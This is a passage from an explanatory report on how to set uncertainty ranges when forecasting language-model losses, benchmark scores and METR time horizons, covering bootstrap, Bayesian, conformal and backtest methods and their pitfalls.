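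In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. This is the fit with the uncertain $B$ and $\beta$ above. They drew 4,000 bootstrap samples and found a standard error of 0.018 for the exponent. The resulting 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the width of the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

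One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors then explained the cause. The fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped too early. In the bootstrap, each refit barely moved from its starting values, so the refits all gave similar results. The same fault affected the main estimate, which implied that the best use of compute was about 70 training tokens per parameter. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, and the corrected fit also gives about 20.

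A later check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), extracted the data from the figure more precisely and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the original solution. The dispute is over, but forecasters could easily repeat the error. They can guard against it by starting each refit from several different points and checking that the parameters move. Rounding can also distort a forecast. DeepMind's paper rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

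### Bayesian ranges

A Bayesian forecast starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the curve's parameters that the forecaster chooses before seeing the pilots' results. The forecaster then gives more weight to parameter values that predict those results well. From this updated distribution (the posterior), the forecaster draws many sets of parameters, usually with a random-walk algorithm called MCMC. Each set gives a prediction for the target, and the forecaster adds scatter to the predictions and takes percentiles as before.

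For a straight-line fit without real prior knowledge, the Bayesian and ordinary prediction intervals are identical, and both are based on a Student's t distribution. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) notes this equivalence in forecasting the full-scale loss of recommendation models from small runs.

Prior knowledge helps when the pilots are inconclusive. In the six-pilot example, the upper end of the wide range, a score of 82%, depends on loss floors below zero. If the forecaster rules those out and sets the floor at zero, a curve through the expected losses of the smallest and largest pilots gives a loss of 0.85 at the target, which is a score of 67%. Noise in the pilots could push the score somewhat higher, but most of the range between 67% and 82% is implausible. A confident prior can narrow the range just as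 easily when it is wrong, so the forecaster should try at least one other reasonable prior.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, also included the shape of the curve in the prior. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some with sudden changes of slope and some that rose before falling again. They then trained a neural network to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its first part. On 192 real language-model curves, the prior with changes of slope gave the true results a higher probability than a prior restricted to smooth curves.

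Their ranges are still poorly calibrated. Lee and colleagues averaged the squared gaps between nominal and actual coverage at many levels. On the language-model curves, their method scored 0.062 and the MCMC methods scored between 0.099 and 0.135. The square root of 0.062 is about 0.25, so if the published figures follow the stated formula, coverage was typically off by around 25 percentage points. That is better than MCMC, but a forecaster couldn't rely on a 90% range from either to contain the true value 90% of the time.

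A neural network can also learn to predict a range without a prior over curves. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts five percentiles of a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of results, but training doesn't guarantee this for larger models. A forecaster should therefore first check how often the range contains the actual result on finished runs.

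### Conformal ranges

Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from the errors on runs left out of the fit. The forecaster fits the curve to some of the runs, predicts the others (the calibration set) and records the size of each error, usually as a difference in log loss. For a 90% range with $n$ calibration errors, the errors are sorted from smallest to largest, and the half-width is the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, with the position rounded up to a whole number. This needs at least nine errors, and a 95% range needs at least 19.

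The method doesn't require normally distributed errors or a correct curve. An inaccurate curve has large errors on the calibration set, so its range is wide. The method does assume that the calibration errors and the target's error are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. If they are, the target's error is no more likely than the others to be one of the largest, and the range has at least the stated coverage.

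In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) tested conformal intervals on simulated data modelled on Pythia, a family of small open language models. At compute levels beyond the fitted range, ordinary 95% intervals reached only 61.3% joint coverage, while conformal intervals with a 90% target reached 89.7%.

The 61.3% figure probably makes ordinary prediction intervals look worse than they are. Joint coverage normally requires every held-out result to fall inside its interval. Ten independent, perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would all contain their results only 60% of the time, though the errors from one fitted curve are far from independent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also call the ordinary intervals confidence intervals. If those intervals leave out the scatter of new results, part of the shortfall comes from that omission rather than from extrapolation.

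The 89.7% is harder to apply to a real forecast. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove their coverage guarantee without assuming a particular distribution of errors, but this kind of conformal guarantee still requires the errors to be exchangeable. Extrapolation errors normally grow with distance from the pilots, so an error at 100 times the pilots' compute isn't exchangeable with errors close to them. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review of methods for measuring uncertainty, states that conformal intervals don't control extrapolation outside the calibration data.

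In the six-pilot example, suppose a forecaster knows the exact spread of errors at 10 times the largest pilot's compute, makes a 90% range from it and applies the same range at 100 times. Coverage falls to about 81% if the floor is known and about 52% if it is estimated, even though the power law is correct. To calibrate the range at the right distance, the forecaster would need results from models as large as the target, and a lab with those results would have little need for the forecast.

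Bryant and Liu partly solve this by calibrating the range on errors from extrapolating in the same direction as the forecast, from less compute to more. They sort the runs by compute, fit the curve to the lowest 40%, and record its errors on all the remaining runs. They repeat this with the cutoff raised by 5 percentage points at a time until it passes 85%, then take percentiles of all the recorded errors. Because positive and negative errors have separate percentiles, a curve that usually predicts too high a loss gets a lopsided range.

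This is much better than holding out runs at random, and a lab with a few dozen pilot runs should probably use it. The errors still aren't independent, since each run appears in many of the tests, and most of the errors come from shorter extrapolations than the actual forecast. A forecaster can correct for extrapolation distance by dividing each error by the standard error that the ordinary formula gives for that prediction. Multiplying the percentile of these scaled errors by the formula's standard error at the target gives the half-width of the range. This works even if the formula's standard errors are all too large or too small by the same factor, as long as they grow correctly with distance.

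### When the curve has the wrong shape

The covariance formula, the bootstrap and a Bayesian fit of a single curve all assume that the true curve belongs to the chosen family. A conformal range reflects a wrong curve shape only to the extent that the shape caused errors on the calibration runs. All four methods miss a bend in the curve between the largest pilot run and the target.

The choice of curve matters even for modest extrapolations. On a set of 400 language models, Bryant and Liu found that the Chinchilla formula had a typical error of 0.9% of the loss on the data it was fitted to. When they fitted it to the runs that used less compute and predicted the tenth that used the most, the error was 2.2%. Their own formula had an error of 0.5% on the same held-out models. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors on 112 high-compute runs were 3.9 times as large as those of another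 new formula. Bootstrapping the Chinchilla formula would not have revealed the error that comes from choosing it, because every refit uses the same formula.

The curve that best fits the pilots does not reliably give the best forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted scores directly to compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. It compared a simple power law for the log of the score with a more flexible curve that allows one change of slope. The flexible curve fitted the small models more closely, but its average error on larger ones was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the power law. Each curve did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

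Krajewski and colleagues also found that direct forecasts were more accurate than two-stage ones, because errors from the first stage carry over into the second. But when Bhagia and colleagues made direct forecasts from model size and training data, they missed by more than 30 points on average, far more than with their two-stage method. The two groups used different formulas and models, so these results don't show which approach is better in general, and a forecaster with enough pilots should try both.

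A forecast that hardly changes as the lab adds larger pilots can still be wrong. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the GSM8K mathematics score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ operations. A standard curve fitted to models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations was 13 points too low, and including models with up to $10^{22}$ operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Most of the small models scored close to zero, so their scores gave almost no information about where the rise would begin. The researchers also tested the small models with varying amounts of help from a stronger model, which could see the solution and influenced the choice of each word. A forecast that used these scores, from models with up to $10^{20}$ operations, was within 3 points.

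Fitting several plausible curves exposes some of this error. The forecaster should choose them before seeing the forecasts, and include at least one with a floor or ceiling, one without, and one that allows a change of slope. Each curve then has to predict the largest pilots from the smaller ones, and the forecaster drops or down-weights any that do badly. If the remaining curves have weights $w_j$, forecasts $m_j$ and variances $v_j$, the combined variance is

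$$\text{Var} = \sum_j w_j v_j + \sum_j w_j (m_j - \bar{m})^2$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the weighted average forecast. Suppose three equally weighted curves predict 46%, 50% and 57%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. Any one of them alone would give a 95% range of about ±6 points. Together they give 51% ± 11, and most of the variance comes from the disagreement between them.

When the curves agree, the range is narrow, but they may agree only because they share an assumption. Nearly all the usual formulas are smooth and eventually flatten out, so they can all miss a jump that starts beyond the pilots. Even Lee and colleagues, who used a broad prior, assumed that a training curve still falling where the data stopped would continue without another break, because allowing for unpredictable breaks made the ranges too wide to be useful. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language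 Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit curves that estimate the best score attainable at each level of compute, and report coverage within 2 percentage points of the target on four of six benchmarks. But they tested the curves only at levels of compute that the fitted data already covered, so the result is little evidence that such ranges are reliable beyond those levels.

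## Setting the width from past forecasting errors

A backtest is a forecast of a known result, made only from data that would have been available beforehand. Its error reflects every source of forecast error, including a curve of the wrong shape, which the uncertainty formulas for a fitted curve leave out. If a method has missed by 5 points when forecasting a given distance ahead, a range of ±2 points at that distance is hard to defend, even if the covariance matrix implies one that narrow. However, forecasters rarely have more than a handful of backtests that resemble the real forecast.

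### Running the backtest

1. Fix the whole method in advance, including the curve, the rule for dropping runs and the list of benchmarks.
2. Hide the largest models, with their losses and their checkpoints.
3. Fit the curve to the remaining models and forecast the hidden ones.
4. Record each signed error (the result minus the forecast) and its distance, which is the hidden model's compute divided by that of the largest model in the fit.
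5. Move the cutoff and repeat, to get errors at several distances.
6. Take the range from the errors at the distance of the real forecast.

The sign of the errors matters because a method can miss in the same direction every time, as van Adrichem and colleagues' ordinary curve for GSM8K scores did. A forecaster who sees this pattern should move the centre of the range as well as widen it. But three errors with the same sign are weak evidence of bias, since chance alone produces them a quarter of the time.

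If the hidden models score in a different part of the benchmark's range from the target, it is better to record the errors on the logit scale, because the same error in the loss changes a score less near the ends of the range than in the middle.

### How few errors this leaves

Suppose a lab has trained eight model sizes, spaced half an order of magnitude apart in compute, and wants at least four of them in every fit. For one benchmark, it gets four errors at about 3 times the compute of the largest fitted model, three at 10 times, two at about 30 times and one at 100 times. If the lab then forecasts the score of a model with 100 times the compute of its largest one, it has only one relevant error, but a 95% conformal range needs at least 19.

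Testing ten benchmarks gives ten errors at that distance, but they all come from one hidden model. If its loss is lower than the curve predicted, most of its scores will probably be above the forecast. For estimating the spread of normally distributed errors, $n$ errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}$$

independent ones. With $\rho$ at 0.5, ten errors are worth about three. The 95% range is then $\pm\,t\,r$, where $r$ is the root mean square of the errors and $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $n_{\text{eff}}$ degrees of freedom. If $r$ is 4 points, ten independent errors give ±8.9 points and three give ±12.7. With only one hidden model, the lab can't estimate $\rho$ either, because an error that all ten benchmarks share looks the same as a lasting bias.

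The tails of the error distribution are the hardest part to estimate. With three past errors, the next one has a 1 in 4 chance of being larger than all of them. With ten, the chance is 1 in 11. So few errors therefore give almost no information about where the outer 5% begins, and the width of a 95% range comes mainly from the assumed distribution.

A second hidden model from the same family may add very little information. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the scores of a 7B and a 13B model, which used about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest pilot. Their main method uses the loss on the correct answer. They also tried two other losses, one measured on general web text and one that takes the wrong answers into account. The table gives the absolute error of each forecast in percentage points.

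| Test | Correct answer: 7B | 13B | Web text: 7B | 13B | With wrong answers: 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
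| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

The main method's errors in the 7B and 13B columns have a correlation of 0.97, so the sixteen errors amount to about eight separate observations, all of which depend on the same sixteen pilots. The errors also fall into two groups, averaging 1.1 points on the first four tests and 6.9 on the other four.

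A forecaster could have guessed which group a test would fall into from the checkpoint noise of a 1.3B pilot. Over the pilot's last ten checkpoints, the loss on the correct answer varied least on the four tests with small errors. Bhagia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between this noise and the error of the second stage, across ten tests. Without WinoGrande, the correlation drops to about 0.33. Checkpoint noise is a reasonable warning of large errors, but it can't set the width of a range.

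### How error grows with distance

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, reports one of the first large backtests of this kind. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores and used it to forecast the stronger models' scores. For overall scores on the broad tests BIG-Bench and MMLU, the mean error was 6 points for forecasts one order of magnitude of compute ahead, and it rose gradually with distance. Individual tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few had far larger errors.

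Bhagia and colleagues measured the effect of distance by dropping pilots from their set. With all sixteen pilots, which together used 3.2% of the 7B model's compute, the MMLU forecast was off by 1.3% of the score. With pilots that used 0.1%, it was off by about 12%. Using larger pilots helped more than training small ones for longer. The ARC forecasts got slightly better with less pilot compute, which suggests that their errors with all sixteen pilots had little to do with distance.

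Schaeffer and colleagues forecast a 12B model's pass rate in mathematics. The forecasts, like the fitted parameters, became reliable only once the largest pilot was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or about one and a half for the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. For a single attempt, the error then levelled off at roughly 10% of the negative log of the pass rate. An error of that size would put the forecast within about 3 points of a true pass rate of 50%, and between 3.7% and 6.8% for a true rate of 5%. These errors all come from one model and 128 problems, so they show how close the pilots should be but not how much the error would vary from one target to another.

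When a lab has no errors at the right distance, it can extrapolate from shorter ones. A simple rule combines a fixed amount of noise with an error that grows in proportion to distance:

$$r(d) = \sqrt{r_0^2 + (b\,d)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in orders of magnitude, $r_0$ is the typical error at zero distance, and $b$ is the growth per order of magnitude. If the root mean square error is 2.2 points at half an order of magnitude and 3.2 at one, the rule gives about 5.5 at two.

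Real errors may not grow so steadily. Delphi is a series of open models trained with the same recipe at different levels of compute. *Meta Models* (2026) forecasts the loss of the larger Delphi models from 81 smaller runs, using a general-purpose prediction network to correct a fitted scaling law. The mean errors were 0.005, 0.006 and 0.032 at about 3, 33 and 333 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Based on the errors at 3 and 33 times, the rule would have predicted an error below 0.008 at 333 times, less than a quarter of the actual error. Delphi has only one run at that level, so chance may explain part of the increase. Still, a forecaster should treat the width of a range based on shorter backtests as a minimum.

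### What newer methods have achieved

Several newer methods have smaller errors than these, mostly because they use more information than one average score per model. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that models improve at different rates on different questions in the same benchmark. They ask each of eight small models every question 100 times and group the questions by how the pass rate rises with model size. They then fit a separate curve to each group, drop groups without a clear trend, and convert the combined forecast into a score for the full benchmark. Their forecasts for a 70B model had a mean error of 1.55 points over eight benchmarks, and the largest error was 2.68 points. Four rival methods had mean errors between 3.1 and 5.3 points on the same model.

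The conversion to the full benchmark uses an existing model's scores as a guide. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2-72B, which is about the same size as the target and scored within 6 points of it on every benchmark. A developer training a model well beyond any existing one wouldn't have such a guide.

Other methods forecast the rest of a training run from its beginning. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used the first 20% of each run to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that converts loss into accuracy. The logistic curve had the larger error even though it was given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. On model families not used for fitting, the logistic curve's error was about four times as large as on new seeds of familiar models. The network's 80% ranges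 contained 77.6% of results, which is good calibration for forecasts that reach at most five times the compute already used.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, forecast further ahead within a single training run. They gave a 7B model worked solutions from an expert and measured how well it predicted each next word, for instance how often the expert's word was among its five most likely. Such measures are useful even before the model can solve the problems itself. They chose one of 80 measures for each benchmark by testing which extrapolated best within the early checkpoints, without looking at the final result. Using the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast scores at the end of the run, about 18 times as many steps in. These forecasts missed by 2.4 points on average over ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for forecasts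 from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

However, the average hides large differences between benchmarks. The new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. On ARC-Easy they missed by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss missed by 0.1. On OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute missed by less than 0.1. Patel and colleagues still describe the new measures as comparable on the five benchmarks where they weren't best. A forecaster couldn't have known beforehand which method would do best on each benchmark.

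Forecasting is hardest when the pilots score almost zero, and hints help most there. Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, van Adrichem and colleagues report a median error of 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a 32B model that scored 12%. With hints, the forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points. On Delphi, where a stronger model supplied the hints, the mean error across nine cutoffs was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the pilots had only 0.03% of the target's compute. All nine forecasts were for the same run, so they count as one success at several distances from the target.

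### Tasks that don't follow a curve

These results come mostly from tasks that improve smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed a simple, predictable trend as loss fell. On other tasks, performance fell as models grew, rose and then fell, or showed no trend. They also counted sudden jumps as irregular, although an S-curve can sometimes fit one, so other methods might be able to forecast more than 39% of the tasks.

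Scores on the same task can also scale differently in different studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another, where the number of answer options and other details differed. A backtest on someone else's version of a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to forecasting errors on one's own version. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026), a review, still calls the results of this line of work mixed, and explains that forecasting scores involves the difficulties of forecasting loss as well as additional ones.

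Epoch AI found that multiple-choice tests were especially common among the tasks with the largest errors. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why scores on specific tasks are much harder to predict than loss. Bhagia and colleagues cite it for one major obstacle, which is that a model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the strongest wrong option 1%, so it gets the question right. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

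As a remedy, Bhagia and colleagues tried forecasting a loss that includes the wrong options. The final forecasts got worse on average, as the table shows, even though the conversion from loss to score became more accurate. They got worse because the new loss varies too little. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to a score of 83%, so an error of 0.01 in the loss can move the forecast by many points.

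### Why published errors are too small

A forecaster who borrows an error from a paper will probably do worse than the paper did, partly because of how the paper's tasks were chosen. The low errors that Krajewski and colleagues report are for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of their pilots, and come from curves fitted only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. That rule allows no forecast for a benchmark on which every pilot scores at chance. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of their main results because the scores were noisy. Van Adrichem and colleagues' main comparison, however, excludes pairs of model family and benchmark in which every model scored above zero. An ordinary curve has the most nonzero scores to fit in those pairs, so if the 21-point median comes from the remaining pairs, it exaggerates how badly ordinary forecasts do in general.

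The choice of metric matters too. Bhagia and colleagues scored the models on the text of the answers because the small pilots scored close to chance when they had to choose a letter. To forecast MMLU scored by letter, they had to use checkpoints from the target models' own training, covering up to about the first half of training for the 7B model and the first quarter for the 13B. The errors were below half a point, but much of the training compute had already been used by the time these forecasts could be made.

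Some scores also hardly change, so small errors are easy to achieve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, always guessing the average past score on Social IQa gives an error of only 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the paper's network. On BoolQ, the network's error is 5.3 points, not far below the 7.0 of a constant guess. A forecast's error is easier to interpret alongside the error of a constant guess.

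Choosing the method after seeing the results can shrink errors even more. In the table of Bhagia and colleagues' results, picking the best of the three losses for each test cuts the mean error on the 7B model from 3.8 points to 1.0. Using those picks for the 13B model gives a mean error of 2.0 points, and this check is still lenient because both models share the same pilots. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' 1.55-point error comes from the best of several versions that they compared on the same 70B model. Three other ways of grouping the questions had mean errors between 2.5 and 3.1 points, and keeping the groups without a clear trend raised the error to 2.6.

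Random variation between seeds can have a larger effect than any of these choices. Van Adrichem and colleagues got a mean error of 3.3 points on Delphi by averaging several training runs at most levels of compute. With only the original run at each level, which is all most labs would have, the mean error was 10.2 points.

Finally, researchers are more likely to publish forecasts that worked. Nobody knows how many failed forecasts are missing, but an example shows how much they could matter. Suppose forecasting errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and only forecasts within 5 points of the result are published. The mean absolute error is 4.0 points for all forecasts but 2.3 points for the published ones.

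Doubling a published mean error before using it seems reasonable, though this is a judgement rather than a measured correction. It matches the change from 1.0 to 2.0 points in the table. Xu and colleagues' error also doubled, to 3.1 points, when they applied their question groups to a model with a different architecture. A lab that has run its own backtest with a method fixed in advance doesn't need to double the resulting error.

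### From a mean error to a 95% range

Most papers report the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses without their signs. If the errors are normal and average zero, this is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, of the standard deviation. A 95% range is therefore

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\text{MAE} \approx \pm\,2.46\;\text{MAE}$$

Epoch AI's mean error of 6 points at one order of magnitude translates to a range of about ±15 points. A range of ±6 points would cover only 58% of outcomes.

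The sixteen errors from Bhagia and colleagues' main method average 4.0 points in absolute size, which gives a 95% range of ±9.8 points. If the errors are normally distributed, about one of the sixteen should fall outside that range, but three do, all on the two ARC tests. Allowing for the small number of errors widens the range slightly. If the sixteen carry as much information as eight independent errors, Student's t replaces 1.96 with 2.31 and the range becomes about ±11.5 points.

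The larger problem is that the average combines easy and hard tests. Converting each group's average error separately gives ±2.7 points for the four easy tests and ±17 for the four hard ones. If those figures are right, a single range of ±9.8 would almost always contain the score on an easy test but would miss it about a quarter of the time on a hard one. A forecaster who can tell the groups apart beforehand, perhaps from checkpoint noise, should give them separate ranges.

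The conversion also fails when the errors share a sign. If a method's forecasts are always about 12 points too low, its mean absolute error is about 12 and the formula gives ±29 points around the wrong centre. Raising the forecast by 12 points would allow a much narrower range. Near 0% or 100%, errors can't be symmetric, so the forecaster should do the calculation on the logit scale.

Occasional large misses affect the far tails more than the 95% range. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal, the multiplier rises from 2.5 to 2.9 for a 95% range and from 3.2 to 5.3 for a 99% range. A forecaster with a dozen backtests can't tell these two distributions apart, so a 99% range based on so few errors is mostly guesswork.

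For a median error, the multiplier is 2.9, so van Adrichem and colleagues' median error of 4.3 points gives a range of about ±12.5 points. Ranges based on a median error require more caution, because the median doesn't reflect how large the worst misses are. A method that is off by 4 points on most models and by 60 on a few can have the same median error as one that is never off by more than 10.

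## Ranges for forecasts by release date and how they have fared

Outsiders usually forecast benchmark scores from a frontier model's release date, because developers announce the date but seldom publish the model's compute, training data or amount of post-training. Without those details, outsiders can rarely use pilot runs or backtests. The date stands in for compute, data, algorithms and spending, which tend to grow or improve over time. The forecaster can't tell how much each factor contributed, so the forecast holds only while these factors together keep raising scores at about the same pace.

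### Fitting a trend to the best models

The forecaster lists the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to their scores by release date. Percentage scores go on the logit scale, and quantities that grow exponentially go on a log scale. The range then has four parts:

$$\text{Var} = \sigma_{\text{start}}^2 + d^2\sigma_{\text{slope}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{scatter}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{change}}^2$$

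The uncertainty in a forecast by release date comes from error in the starting level, uncertainty in the slope, the scatter of individual records around the line, and the chance that the pace changes. The slope's contribution grows with the time $d$ to the target date. As with pilot runs, the scatter already includes measurement error, so the forecaster should add more only if the new model's score will be noisier than the old ones.

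The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when it came out in November 2025.

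Suppose a forecaster wants the record at the end of 2026, about 400 days later. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods, and each one gives a different forecast:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time (95% interval) | Forecast for end of 2026 | Range from the doubling time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 21 hours | 17 to 28 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 42 hours | 28 to 67 hours |
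| Since 2024 | 89 days | 114 hours | No interval published |

The interval in the first row comes from METR's older set of tasks, which gives almost the same doubling time. The first two ranges barely touch, and the third forecast is far outside both. Each interval assumes a constant pace over its period, so it leaves out the largest uncertainty, whether the pace has changed. More careful fitting doesn't settle the question. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data, and they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

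The forecaster can give the three trends equal weight and measure uncertainty in doublings. The differences between the trends, which come from the choice of period, contribute 1.03 to the variance, about 70% of the total. Uncertainty in the slope adds 0.10. If individual models scatter around the trend by 0.4 doublings (about 32%), the starting model and the future one each add 0.16. The standard deviation is then 1.2 doublings. The central forecast is 46 hours, with a 60% range of 23 to 93 hours and a 95% range of about 9 to 240.

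Past periods also can't represent a change that starts after the forecast, and one may already have begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report on Anthropic which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a forecaster starts from the 131-day trend and allows a 30% chance that the pace doubles halfway to the target date, the central forecast would rise by 37%. The variance would increase by 0.49, almost five times as much as the uncertain slope adds.

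Fitting only the record-setters introduces a bias too. When several models have similar abilities, the one with the luckiest measurement sets the record. If the luck is always about the same size, it raises the whole line equally, and forecasts of the next measured record remain correct. If measurements get noisier over time, as measurements of time horizons have, later records contain more luck and the trend looks too steep.

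### Why time-horizon intervals widen

METR's test has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the task's length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR computes an interval by bootstrapping over groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts. The results below are for the current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

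| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 2.1× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8× |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.7× |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5× |

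For a model with a one-hour horizon, the test has plenty of shorter tasks that the model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails, so the results show directly where success falls to half. For Opus 4.6, the test has few tasks long enough that it usually fails them. None takes more than 30 hours, and Cotra counts only 19 software tasks over eight hours, of which the model solved 14 at least once. Its 50% point therefore depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve at shorter task lengths.

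A small error in that slope has a large effect on the horizon. If the results establish that a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula puts its 50% horizon at $4^{1/\beta}$ hours. That is 10 hours with $\beta$ at 0.6, 5.7 hours at 0.8 and 32 hours at 0.4. Lowering the slope raises the horizon by much more than an equal increase in the slope reduces it, which explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so lopsided.

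Testing Opus 4.5 on more long tasks reduced the uncertainty in its horizon. On the older set, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The current set has 31 such tasks, and the upper end of the interval fell to about 12 hours. But METR timed humans on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others would take.

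The dependence on the slope can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed very easy tasks occasionally, and fitting those failures made the curve shallower, which moved the 50% point out to longer tasks. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to about 7 hours.

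Errors in the task lengths add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the correction. All of the adjusted estimates fall within the published interval, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

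### How much of that interval belongs in a forecast

METR's intervals express uncertainty about ability, meaning how much the horizon might differ with other tasks of the same kind. A forecast of the next horizon that METR publishes from the same tasks needs a narrower allowance for measurement error, just as a forecast for a fixed benchmark needs to allow only for variation between repeated attempts at the same questions. Little of the variation comes from repeated attempts. For example, according to METR's page, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed another third.

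A change of evaluation software gave a rough measure of the repeat error. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old system and its new one, with these results:

| Model | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

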